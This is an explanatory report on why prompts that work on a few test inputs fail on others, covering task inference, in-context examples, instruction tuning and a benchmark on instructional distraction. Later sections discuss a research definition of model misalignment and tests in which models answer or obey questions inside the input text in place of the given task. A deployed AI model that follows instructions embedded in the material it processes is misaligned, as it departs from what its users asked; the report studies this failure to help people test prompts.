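# Why a prompt that works on a few examples can fail on other inputs

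## Prompts, examples and the failure in question

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A prompt is all the text the model receives for a single request. Many prompts reuse an instruction. For example, a firm writes a request for a summary, and its software attaches a different email or report to it each time. The same instruction can produce good summaries of the first five texts and then, on the sixth, lead the model to continue writing the email instead of summarizing it.

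### From prompt to output

The unit of prediction is the token, a word or a fragment of one. From the prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, had about 50,000 of them). The software around the model picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the text, and the model computes again. If $x$ is the whole prompt and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ are the tokens of the output, the probability of that output is

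$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls this contextual generation, with the prompt as the context. The formula has no separate term for the task. The instruction and the email are both part of $x$, and the word "summarise" affects the output only through the probabilities. In most uses, the software also picks tokens partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one, so the same prompt can give different outputs when sent twice.

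Developers build these models in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes a first stage, pre-training, in which developers feed a model billions or trillions of pieces of content over weeks or months. This produces a base model, which has been trained only to predict the next piece of text.

A base model completes documents, and it treats a request as the start of one. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, part of an online course on the later stages of training, shows how the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, continued the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The model supplied George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A slide from Berkeley CS 288 (2026), a university course, shows a request to translate "The hippopotamus ate my homework"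 into Chinese, continued with a second request about a giraffe. That is a reasonable guess about a document, since a page with one translation exercise often has another. Jurafsky and Martin describe a similar failure from early work with GPT models, in which the prompt asked for "The small dog" in French and the output was an English sentence about the small dog crossing the road.

In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, described the problem as a gap between predicting the next word and doing the task a user wants. OpenAI addressed it with a second round of training. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), paid labellers wrote demonstrations of good responses to prompts that customers had submitted, then ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt. OpenAI trained a second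 model to predict those rankings and adjusted GPT-3 to produce outputs that this second model scored highly. The labellers preferred outputs from a version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to outputs from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A model given further training of this kind so that it carries out requests is called an instruction-tuned model, and nearly everyone who uses a chatbot today is using one.

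Instruction tuning changes the model's probabilities but not the procedure by which it generates text. The chapter *Instruction Fine-Tuning* in the RLHF Book explains that a chat template, a fixed pattern of special markers, arranges the user's messages into a sequence of tokens, which the model then continues. OpenAI said its second round of training used less than 2 per cent of the compute and data used for pre-training, and described the effect as unlocking abilities GPT-3 already had. The tendency to complete documents is therefore much weaker in these models, but there is no reason to assume it has gone. The contrast with base models is also less sharp than it was because, according to the RLHF Book lecture, changes in training data are making newer base models more flexible.

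### Two meanings of "a few examples"

A reusable prompt has an instruction and an input text, which is the text the model should work on and changes from case to case. It may also have in-context examples, which are solved cases that show the model what the writer wants. The Berkeley course reworks its failed translation request by adding such examples. The new prompt has two English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its Chinese translation, and then the hippopotamus sentence and an equals sign. The most likely continuation is now a Chinese sentence about a hippopotamus, although the prompt contains no instruction. A prompt with several solved cases is a few-shot prompt, and one with none is a zero-shot prompt. Some prompts also have boundary markers, which are visible labels that show where the input text begins and ends.

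When someone says that a prompt "works on a few examples", though, they usually mean that they ran it on a few input texts and liked the outputs. These texts are test inputs, which are easy to confuse with in-context examples because both involve a small number of cases and both make people more confident in the prompt. An in-context example is part of $x$ for every later request, so it changes what the model produces. A test input only gives the person checking some evidence, without changing the system, and how much evidence it gives depends on how the tested texts compare with the ones still to come.

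A prompt can contain five in-context examples without having been tested on any inputs, or contain no examples and have been tested on five inputs. The same case cannot serve as both an example and a test input, because a prompt that already contains the desired answer for a text cannot be fairly tested on that text.

Someone approving a prompt needs to know how it will perform beyond the test inputs. The input population is all the texts the system will receive in use, in the proportions in which they arrive. The failure rate is the share of that population for which the output is unacceptable. If the test inputs come from that population, five good outputs are five observations from it, and the failure rate on the rest must still be inferred.

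### A prompt for summarising a firm's post

Take a furniture supplier that wants a short summary at the top of every message it receives. The messages include orders, complaints, contracts, newsletters and the odd job application. An employee writes a zero-shot prompt, "Summarise the following text in one or two sentences", and the firm's software pastes each message below it, without boundary markers. One morning this arrives:

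> Thank you for the pro forma invoice for the twelve desks, which came this morning. It lists £1,200 plus VAT at 20 per cent. We had planned to pay on delivery, but we can pay this week if that secures the March date. Could you confirm the total we should transfer?

Here are four outputs that a model might return.

| Output | Task it performs |
|---|---|
| The customer has the invoice for twelve desks, offers to pay this week to secure delivery in March, and asks for the total. | Summarising the message |
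| Please also let us know which reference to put on the transfer, so that your accounts team can match it to our order. | Continuing the message |
| A pro forma invoice is a preliminary bill that a seller sends to a buyer before supplying the goods. | Defining a term in the message |
| The total is £1,440, made up of £1,200 and £240 VAT. | Answering the question in the message |

Summarising is the intended task, which is what the prompt's writer wants the model to do on every input text. The other three are competing tasks, which the same prompt and input text could also reasonably call for. An output that performs a competing task instead of the intended one is a wrong-task output, even if it does that task well, as these do. The arithmetic in the last row is right and the customer would be glad of it, but it is useless at the top of a message whose reader wanted to know what the message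 was about.

The message and all four outputs are constructed, and some rows resemble real behaviour more closely than others. The best recent parallels come from translation. In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, and asked it to translate English sentences into four languages. Among the failures they print, the model replied to the source sentence as if in conversation when the target was Chinese, elaborated on its topic when the target was Russian or Japanese, and continued the source text when the target was Arabic. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers a question in English instead of translating it into Spanish. Continuing and answering are therefore well documented as competing tasks, at least when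 the intended task is translation. There seems to be no documented case of a model writing definitions when the prompt asked for a summary, so the definition row shows only what such an output would look like.

### Wrong task or poor work

Suppose the model had returned a fifth output: "The customer has paid for twelve desks and asks the firm to confirm delivery in March." This is a summary, so the model would have done the intended task, but done it badly because the summary is false. The customer has paid nothing and asked about the total.

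Errors of this sort are a known risk of summarising. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, distinguishes extractive summaries, which select the most important sentences of the source, from abstractive ones, which paraphrase them. It finds abstractive summaries more prone to false statements because rewording can introduce them. The 2025 taxonomy also separates the two failures. It classes the question that should have been translated into Spanish as a departure from the instruction. Its example of contextual inconsistency is an output that places the source of the Nile in the "mountain ranges" of Central Africa when the supplied text mentioned only Central Africa.

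Wu and colleagues, by contrast, count any failure to follow the translation instruction as a hallucination, along with translations that stray from the meaning of the source. Their rates for the small Gemma model, from 19 per cent of sentences for Chinese to 42 per cent for Arabic, therefore cover much more than wrong-task outputs and don't measure how often the model switches tasks.

The distinction matters because the two failures call for different checks and often for different repairs. To catch the false summary, someone has to compare it with the message, detail by detail. Anyone who asks what kind of text the definition of a pro forma invoice is can see that it isn't a summary, but a check for false statements would miss the failure because the definition contains none. The causes differ too. A model that misreports a payment has got the content wrong, whereas one that defines a term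 may be able to summarise the same message and might well have done so if the prompt had been worded differently.

Some outputs are hard to classify. In *CKEditor Summarize Option Frequently Returns Original Text Without Summarizing*, arwillame reported that the "summarize" button in a web editor often returned the original text unchanged. A tester could label this as copying, which is a different task, or as a summary that failed to shorten anything. The distinction makes no difference to the user, but the tester has to choose one label and use it consistently.

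The rest of this report is mainly about wrong-task outputs. The same testing methods work for both failures, since a sample of input texts and a rule for scoring the outputs will reveal false summaries as readily as stray definitions.

### How early users of GPT-3 met the problem

This failure has existed since people began prompting language models. The history below covers models that OpenAI's customers used in 2020 and the year or two after, so it can't show how often current models go wrong. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) reports that users shared most working techniques on blogs and social media, and calls the essayist Gwern's survey of GPT-3 the most comprehensive.

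Gwern began experimenting with the GPT-3 base model in June 2020, mostly on creative writing. When asked for literary parodies, the model would start one and then switch to one-line reviews of famous novels, or to fan fiction with self-indulgent prefaces. A request to summarise the plot of Harry Potter in the style of Hemingway might produce a dozen profane reviews of twentieth-century literature. GPT-2, the previous model, had been worse, and could switch from a poem to a news article after a few lines. GPT-3 kept to the parody form once the prompt included the first two or three sentences of a parody.

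Gwern wanted to find out what GPT-3 could do at all, and one good output from any prompt is enough to show that. Gwern estimated that, with a good prompt, perhaps one poem in three to five was worth showing to others, which is a fine rate for someone who can throw the rest away. The furniture supplier, however, has one prompt, must handle whatever messages arrive, and has nobody to discard the bad outputs.

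Instruction tuning did not immediately solve the problem. In *Verbatim prompt completion in instruct series*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a customer described testing a ready-made "Notes to summary" prompt twice on davinci-instruct-beta, an early instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. The model wrote the summary in one test but repeated the text of the prompt in the other. Another user advised a more explicit instruction that named the kind of summary wanted, such as meeting minutes. The thread probably dates from 2021 or soon after, as OpenAI first deployed models of this family in January 2021.

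The customer used the same input in both tests, so this is not a case of a prompt failing on a new input. The output varied from one run to the next, which the random sampling of tokens is enough to explain. In a second thread, *Examples are not working properly*, a user ran OpenAI's own published example of a summarising prompt several times without changing the settings and also got somewhat different results, most of which just echoed the input. One reply said that an instruct model handled that example better.

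A prompt can therefore fail on a new text or on one where it succeeded a minute earlier. Both can still happen with newer models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists inconsistent outputs on identical or similar inputs among the shortcomings of current systems.

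## How the prompt and the input together settle the task

If the furniture supplier sent one message through the same prompt a hundred times, some of the outputs might be summaries, some continuations and some answers. Someone could sort the outputs by task and count them. With $\tau$ for a task, $x$ for the whole prompt and $y$ for an output, the probability of any one output is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid x)\, P(y \mid \tau, x).$$

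The first factor is the probability that the model performs task $\tau$ given this prompt. The second is the probability of this output among all outputs that perform $\tau$. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) uses a sum of this form and calls the tasks latent, meaning a predictor has to infer them from the text.

A wrong-task output, such as the definition of a pro forma invoice, is a fault in the first factor, while poor work, such as the summary with the false payment, is a fault in the second. The formula holds as a way of counting outputs, regardless of how a model works internally. Whether models do something like inferring a task is an empirical question on which researchers disagree.

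### How an input text changes the odds

People who write prompts tend to think that the instruction sets the task and the input text is only material to work on. But both are part of $x$, so both affect $P(\tau \mid x)$. Call the fixed part of the prompt (the instruction and any in-context examples) $f$ and the input text $u$, and compare just two tasks, summarising ($S$) and continuing ($C$). Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities when evidence arrives, gives

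$$\frac{P(S \mid f,u)}{P(C \mid f,u)} = \frac{P(S \mid f)}{P(C \mid f)} \times \frac{P(u \mid S,f)}{P(u \mid C,f)}.$$

The left side is the odds of a summary against a continuation, given the whole prompt. The first ratio on the right is the same odds given only the fixed part. The last ratio is the probability of this input text when a summary comes next, divided by its probability when the text continues. This ratio tends to be higher for a news report with a proper ending, which is a natural thing to summarise, than for a dialogue that breaks off after a question, which usually has another line of dialogue after it.

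Suppose, using invented figures, that the fixed part of the prompt favours summarising by 20 to 1, a finished news report doubles those odds, and an unfinished dialogue divides them by 50.

| Input text | Odds from the fixed part | Effect of the input text | Final odds | Share of summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished news report | 20 to 1 | × 2 | 40 to 1 | 97.6% |
| Unfinished dialogue | 20 to 1 | ÷ 50 | 0.4 to 1 | 28.6% |

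The chance that five news reports all produce summaries is $0.976^5$, or about 88 per cent. So someone who tests the prompt on five news reports will most likely see five summaries, even though the same prompt produces continuations for 71 per cent of the dialogues.

The example also shows why improvements to a prompt are hard to see on easy inputs. Suppose the writer improves the instruction so that the fixed part favours summarising by 200 to 1. The share of summaries on news reports rises from 97.6 to 99.8 per cent, too small a change to notice in five tests. On dialogues it rises from 28.6 to 80 per cent.

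The first words of the output also affect which task the model performs. Each token becomes part of the context for the next, so an output that opens with "The customer" makes a summary more probable, and one that opens with "Please also" makes a continuation more probable. The first few words can determine what kind of text follows, which fits Gwern's observation that GPT-3 kept to a parody once the prompt included the parody's opening sentences.

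Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely token, would not solve the problem. In the invented example, the model would then probably summarise nearly every news report and continue nearly every dialogue. A model might also settle on one task without this setting. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) raises the possibility that a model selects the single most probable task instead of averaging over several, in which case a small change in the prompt could suddenly change its behaviour.

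### A French sentence continued in French

*Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, by Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell, discusses a GPT-3 prompt consisting of the words "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence. The paper reports that the most common failure is for the model to continue with another French sentence.

Their explanation is close to the formula. GPT-3's probabilities cover the ways a person might continue the text, and someone could well continue this one in French, since the passage to be translated might run to several sentences. A line break after the French makes a translation more likely, and so does changing the instruction to "Translate this French sentence to English". The most reliable prompts leave no reasonable alternative. In one of these, which they call the simple colon prompt, the source follows the label "French:" and the next line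 begins with "English:". They advise writers to look for prompts that are inconsistent with unwanted outputs as well as consistent with wanted ones. In terms of odds, that means wording the fixed part so that it would be very unlikely to appear if any competing task came next.

They also make a claim about in-context examples. A handful of sentence pairs can't teach anyone French vocabulary and grammar, so a model that translates well after seeing them must have known how already. On this view the examples mostly help the model locate a task it has already learned. Their evidence is a set of BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation's wording matches a human reference (higher is better). These are the scores for Curie, the larger of the two GPT-3 models they tested:

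| Prompt format | No examples | One example | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original format | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |

Examples helped a great deal with OpenAI's format, but with the colon format, one example made the translations worse, and ten only brought the score back to where it had been with none. Babbage, the smaller model, showed the same pattern, scoring 23.5 with no examples, 18.0 with one and 24.1 with ten. Reynolds and McDonell examined the outputs and found that the model had treated the single example as an earlier part of the same story, so content from the example appeared in the translation.

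This test covers one language pair, and you can't tell from an average score how many outputs were translations at all. Reynolds and McDonell noticed that with OpenAI's format and no examples, the model often failed completely, writing more French or producing blanks and underscores, as if for a student to fill in. They suspected that removing these cases from the scores would eliminate most of the benefit of examples, but they didn't check. They recommend reporting scores both with and without such cases, which amounts to measuring the two factors of the formula separately.

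### Inferring a task from examples

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) offers a theory of how a model could identify a task without being trained to do so. Documents are coherent over long stretches. A short biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model that predicts such text well must recognize early that it is reading a biography. The same skill works on a prompt that reads "Albert Einstein was German", then "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then "Marie Curie was". The model infers the pattern the lines share and supplies "Polish".

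In the theory, each training document comes from a hidden concept $\theta$, and the prompt's examples all come from one concept $\theta^*$. After $n$ examples, the weight of a rival concept relative to $\theta^*$ contains the factor

$$\exp\big(n \cdot r_n(\theta)\big), \qquad r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{p(\text{examples, test input} \mid \theta)}{p(\text{examples, test input} \mid \theta^*)}.$$

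If $r_n$ settles at a negative number, the rival fades exponentially. At $-0.5$, the factor is about 0.08 after five examples and 0.00005 after twenty.

The difficulty is that prompts are odd documents. Real biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so each join between examples is misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues prove that the model's best guess still becomes the right one as examples accumulate, provided that

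$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} KL_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) > \epsilon_{\text{start}}^{\theta} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}^{\theta}$$

for every rival $\theta$. The left side adds up, over the $k$ tokens of an example, how far the rival's predictions differ from the true concept's. The right side is the error from the starts of examples and the delimiters between them. Longer examples have more tokens and so give more evidence. It follows that the inputs in the examples are informative as well as the answers, which is the same point that the news report and the dialogue illustrate.

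The proof assumes that the model has fitted its training data perfectly and that the prompt's concept is one of the concepts underlying that data. It also assumes that no delimiter is much more likely under one concept than another. According to the paper, a badly chosen delimiter could look like part of the input. The supplier's prompt has a practical version of this problem because the instruction runs straight into the email.

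To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small models on 1,000 artificial documents generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt, but stayed flat when the training documents all came from a single concept. The models also failed on prompts from concepts they had never seen. In some settings they did better with no examples than with a few, and Xie and colleagues suggest this is because the prompt's unusual structure is distracting at first. That may also partly explain why one example hurt Curie's translations.

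### Recognising a task and learning a new one

If examples only help a model locate a task, it shouldn't matter much whether their answers are correct. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, using 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions and six models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3. They put 16 examples in each prompt and compared correct labels with random ones, so that a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". Random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points, and the models usually still did better than with no examples.

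Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most settings. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels from texts in the usual way. So the examples were useful mainly because they showed what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how the two fitted together. One exception was GPT-J, which lost nearly 10 points on classification when every label was wrong.

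Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) showed in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* that the result depended on model size. They distinguish task recognition, in which the model identifies a familiar task and relies on what it already knows, from task learning, in which it picks up a new mapping from inputs to answers. When the labels are random, the model can use only task recognition. To isolate task learning, they replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols and removed every hint about the task from the prompt.

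Across 16 datasets and three families of models, accuracy with random labels barely changed with model size or the number of examples. Even a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters scored about 10 points above chance when given eight such examples. Accuracy with arbitrary symbols rose steeply with both model size and the number of examples, and with sixteen examples the largest GPT-3 model did as well with symbols as with correct, meaningful labels. Pan and colleagues note that most earlier random-label experiments used models of 13 billion parameters or fewer. They also concede that what looks like learning could be a more advanced form of recognition, in which the model maps the symbols back to a concept it already had.

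Later work has found evidence for the distinction inside models. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that task recognition and task learning compete during pre-training, and that stronger competition is associated with worse use of examples. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. The heads most involved in recognition attended more to the examples' labels, while those most involved in learning attended more to the new input.

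Model size matters less than it seemed to in 2023. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters up to a dozen labelled sentences, such as a complaint about cold soup followed by "bar" and a pleasant evening followed by "foo". The models learned these invented labels, and the researchers traced how. Some attention heads record at each label what class of sentence came before it. When the new sentence arrives, other heads find the labels whose recorded class matches and copy them to the output. This look-up works only after at least one label has appeared twice. When the labels were ordinary words that named the classes, the look-up produced the part of the answer that came from the examples, and a separate part of the model produced the part that came from the words' meanings.

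A model can have two sources of guidance that conflict. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) inverted the labels in the examples, so that "positive" meant negative, and concluded that small models cannot flip the meanings of their labels. Written definitions don't necessarily work better. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) moved the definitions in political scientists' instructions for classifying texts to different labels, as if the definition of a rally were listed under "march". On news reports of American protests, Mistral-7B, a small instruction-tuned model, chose the label that fitted the new definitions 10.75 per cent of the time and the original label 55.8 per cent of the time. On party manifestos the figures were 3.2 and 30.3 per cent. Further training on the task raised accuracy under the original labels but didn't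 reliably make the models follow the definitions better. Changing the labels on the examples did redirect the models' answers, and definitions worked much better when the examples agreed with them.

This matters for anyone whose instruction gives a common word a special meaning. If the supplier wrote that a "summary" should be a list of amounts owed, a small model might well return an ordinary summary unless the prompt also included examples of such lists. The experiment used open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, so it can't show how the largest current models would behave.

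Nearly all of this evidence comes from classification, where the model picks from a short list of labels. Summaries have no such list, and *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026), a study of models that process speech, suggests that this difference matters. The study paired each recording with another recording's answer. The models still learned the output format and coped when there were only two or four possible labels, but their transcriptions got worse. Examples with careless answers may therefore do more harm in a summarising prompt than the random-label results suggest.

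### How well the Bayesian account holds up

The best recent evidence for the account comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They asked instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether they would say certain statements. The prompts contained up to 128 examples of answers from someone with a particular personality, such as a narcissist. If $o$ is the odds that the model answers in character after $N$ examples, their equation is

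$$\log o = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $b$ is the log of the odds before any examples, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$ makes each further example count for less than the one before. As examples are added, the probability of an in-character answer, $o/(1+o)$, rises slowly at first, climbs steeply around 50 per cent and then levels off. A fuller version of the equation also covered direct changes to the models' internal activations, and its predictions correlated at 0.98 with behaviour on held-out data.

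The steep middle of the curve matters most to someone testing prompts. At even odds, evidence that doubles the odds moves the probability from 50 to 67 per cent. At 40 to 1, the same evidence moves it from 97.6 to 98.8 per cent. If a prompt is near the crossover point, a difference between inputs that would be harmless elsewhere on the curve can change the model's behaviour. However, Bigelow and colleagues fitted their equation to average behaviour and considered only two alternatives at a time.

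The main evidence against the account comes from a consistency test. Suppose a model had settled beliefs about some hidden variable and revised them only on new evidence. Its own answers tell it nothing new, so if it answered one question over and over, with its earlier answers in view, its probabilities should on average stay where they were. Statisticians call this the martingale property. If $\theta_n$ is the model's set of probabilities after it has given answers $A_1,\dots,A_n$, then

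$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_{n+k} \mid A_1,\dots,A_n] = \theta_n.$$

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that Falck and others found violations of this property in 2024 on artificial tasks, such as generating random numbers, and concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general. Kim and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary multiple-choice questions and found that the probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers, then settled. They take this as a sign that the violation is mostly temporary in normal use, but note that stable averages are necessary for the property and don't prove it.

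These results suggest that Bayes' rule describes average behaviour well in some narrow settings but doesn't exactly describe what a model computes. None of the experiments tests a choice between summarising a text and continuing it. The odds in the worked example therefore help in reasoning about which task an input makes more likely and why several weak cues can add up, but we shouldn't expect to calculate them for a real prompt.

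### Examples that fit more than one rule

Even a perfect reasoner can't recover the intended task from examples that fit two tasks equally well. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) built prompts like this on purpose in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. In one, every example labelled 1 was a favourable film review, and every example labelled 0 was an unfavourable restaurant review. The label could depend on the review's sentiment or its subject. The researchers then tested the model on cases where the two rules give different labels, such as a favourable restaurant review.

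The experiments used sixteen examples per prompt and two versions of GPT-3, the base model and an instruction-tuned one. Both were much more likely to sort reviews by sentiment than by topic, length, punctuation or the presence of a particular word. The two versions differed on tasks that involve a pair of texts, such as answering a question about a passage. The base model tended to follow superficial features, such as whether the question's words also appeared in the passage, while the instruction-tuned model followed the rule that the dataset's makers intended.

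The researchers then tried to steer the models towards the less obvious rule. Without help, the instruction-tuned model followed it in 30.5 per cent of the deciding cases, where 50 per cent would mean no preference. That figure rose to about 52 per cent with added examples that fitted only this rule, to about 55 per cent with either an explicit instruction or labels that named the relevant feature, and to about 64 per cent with an explanation after each example. Results varied a lot around these averages, and the models are now several years old. But the results show that a model can partly keep a strong preference even when the prompt states the task clearly.

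Summarising prompts can have the same defect. Suppose the supplier adds three example orders to the prompt, each with a summary that gives the product, the quantity and the delivery date. These examples fit both "summarise the message" and "extract the order details". Testing the prompt on more orders won't show which rule the model is following, because both rules give the same output. Testing it on a job application would show this, because the application contains no order details to extract.

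The ambiguity applies to test inputs as well. A system that summarises everything and one that summarises only messages that look finished would both produce good summaries of five finished messages.

### What instruction tuning changes

For a base model, the most likely alternative to doing the intended task is usually to continue the input, for example with another paragraph in the customer's voice. Instruction tuning makes such a continuation much less likely, and a helpful reply much more likely, once the chat template has marked the start of the reply.

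A model trained largely on requests and good responses may answer a question inside the input text instead of summarizing the text, because an answer would also be a helpful reply. The message about the twelve desks ends by asking the firm to confirm the total, and nothing in the supplier's prompt shows that this request came from a customer and not from the person giving the instructions. A message that ended "Please send me three suggestions for a smaller desk" would make the model more likely to offer suggestions. The main competing task therefore changes from continuing the text to answering or obeying it, which makes unfinished texts less risky and texts with questions or commands riskier.

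Some of the evidence for this shift is indirect. In experiments by Si and colleagues, an instruction to use the less obvious rule raised the instruction-tuned model's use of it by 24 points and slightly lowered the base model's. Tuning had made the model far more responsive to instructions, and a model can respond to an instruction in the input text as well as to the one above it. Tuned models can also still continue the input. In the 2026 experiments, the small tuned model that failed to translate sometimes replied to the sentence and sometimes continued it. How often current models do either has to be measured.

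Instruction tuning doesn't seem to replace the mechanisms a base model already uses. Gao and Gao found that the heads that look up labels in a base model still do so after tuning. Wei and others, cited by Pan and colleagues, found that instruction tuning strengthened models' reliance on the usual meanings of words more than it improved their ability to learn new mappings. A tuned model may therefore be better at recognising common requests but not much better at learning an unusual task from a few examples.

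### Able to do the task, but doing another

When a model answers the customer's question instead of summarising the message, was it unable to summarise, did it misjudge what the user wanted, or neither? In a 2021 post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, gives a definition that separates these cases. A model is misaligned if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, and it is both

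- capable of outputting A, and
- capable of telling situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

Barnes counts a model as capable of a task if rewording the prompt or a small amount of further training can get it to do the task, as long as this draws on an ability the model already had. A model also counts as capable of a task if it succeeds at another task that requires the first. The conditions are meant to be sufficient for misalignment, so a model that doesn't meet them might still be misaligned in some other way.

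Curie's translations meet the first condition. The colon format raised the score from 18.7 to 33.3 while giving the model no more information about French than OpenAI's format did, so the model already had the ability. The second condition is harder to establish. One could show the model a range of prompts and ask what their writers wanted. If it could tell translation requests from invitations to write more French, but still responded to the requests by writing more French, the definition would apply. If it couldn't tell them apart, the failure would be better explained by an ambiguous prompt or a limited model.

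The first of two objections from commenters on the post concerns what A and B are. If they are exact outputs, the definition requires the model to be able to produce one specific text, which is rarely of interest. If they are properties, such as working code and buggy code, the user prefers working code only when all else is equal. The user may also want the code to be short and clear, and a model that does badly on one of these properties may have done better on others. Someone replied that the definition does rely on all else being equal, and suggested taking A to be the answer the user would consider best and B to be everything worse. They added that a single case is weak evidence about the second condition, because even a model that guessed at random would sometimes appear to know what the user wanted.

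The second objection is that an observer who sees only a model's outputs can't infer one ability from another. The observer can't know that task Y requires task X, because the model may do Y without ever producing X separately. The reply conceded that such inferences require some assumptions about what happens inside the model. It also suggested that a model might plan using knowledge that no prompt could get it to state, much as people have skills they can't describe. The objector answered that if prompting and further training both fail to bring out an ability, that is some evidence that the model lacks it.

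Neither objection seriously weakens the definition as a test for wrong-task outputs. A summary and an answer to the customer's question are different kinds of text, so testers rarely have to weigh a trade-off, and anyone can reword the prompt to check whether the model can summarise the message. But the remark about single cases does apply here, because showing that a model can tell when a user wants a summary requires many prompts, including some whose writers wanted something else.

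*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) notes that a model that fails at a task will often succeed once someone rewords the request, so one failure is not reliable evidence that it lacks the skill. One success is also not strong evidence that the model can do the task in general, particularly if someone chose the case for a demonstration, because models can memorise specific examples or strategies from their training data. Bowman also observes that once someone finds a suitable prompt, the model often does well consistently across different instances of the task. That is some reason for optimism about a prompt that has passed a few tests, though "often" does not specify which prompts or which inputs.

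When the model fails on one message, the supplier can't tell whether it chose the wrong task or couldn't do the right one. Rewording the prompt is a quick way to find out. A success shows that the model did the right task well enough on that message in that run. The next message also contains evidence about which task to do, and that evidence may make the model more likely to choose the wrong one.

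## Inputs on which models do a different task

Instruction-tuned models should be most likely to do a different task when the input contains a question or request of its own. Several research groups have tested this with harmless texts rather than ones written to hijack a system. They give a model a clear instruction, such as to translate a text, along with a text that could itself pass for an instruction. Then they count how often the model follows the text instead.

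### Passages that end in a question

*LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents the most direct of these tests, a benchmark called DIM-Bench. It combines each of four instructions (rewrite the text, proofread it, translate it or change its style) with each of five kinds of input text. The input texts come from existing test sets for language models, so each is itself a task: a maths problem, a request for code, a multiple-choice reasoning question, a multiple-choice question meant to reveal social bias, or a passage followed by a question about it. Each of the 20 combinations has 100 cases, making 2,000 in all.

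The prompts had "Instruction:" before the instruction and "Input:" before the text, which is more help than the supplier's prompt gives. The judge model, a language model that scores other models' outputs, was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It answered two or three yes-or-no questions about each output. For example, when a model should have translated a multiple-choice question into French, the judge checked whether the output was in French, was still a multiple-choice question and kept all the options. An output passed only if it met every criterion.

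The test covered six models: two sizes of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The table shows the share of outputs that passed.

| Input text | All models and instructions | GPT-4o, translation only | Average length in the translation cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problem | 0.738 | 0.96 | 54 tokens |
| Request for code | 0.612 | 0.77 | 37 tokens |
| Reasoning question with options | 0.493 | 0.72 | 62 tokens |
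| Bias question with options | 0.208 | 0.26 | 67 tokens |
| Passage and a question about it | 0.051 | 0.07 | 744 tokens |

When the input was a passage with a question at the end, the models followed the instruction about one time in twenty. Hwang and colleagues checked the failures by hand and found that most were attempts to answer the question. They also found that most outputs had fewer than 200 tokens, although the inputs averaged more than 700 and a translated or proofread text should be about as long as the original. So the very low score doesn't depend only on the judge model.

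GPT-4o also did a different task on other inputs. When told to proofread a request for a JavaScript function that reformats dates, it wrote the function. When told to rewrite a passage about a neighbourhood rummage sale in a casual tone, it answered the question at the end of the passage, which asked who was hardworking and gave three options. Its entire output was "A. The old-timer".

More capable models were not always more likely to do the task they were given. GPT-4o was far better than the smaller Llama model at translating maths problems and requests for code, but it translated only 7 per cent of the passages with questions. GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the test, translated 41 per cent of those passages.

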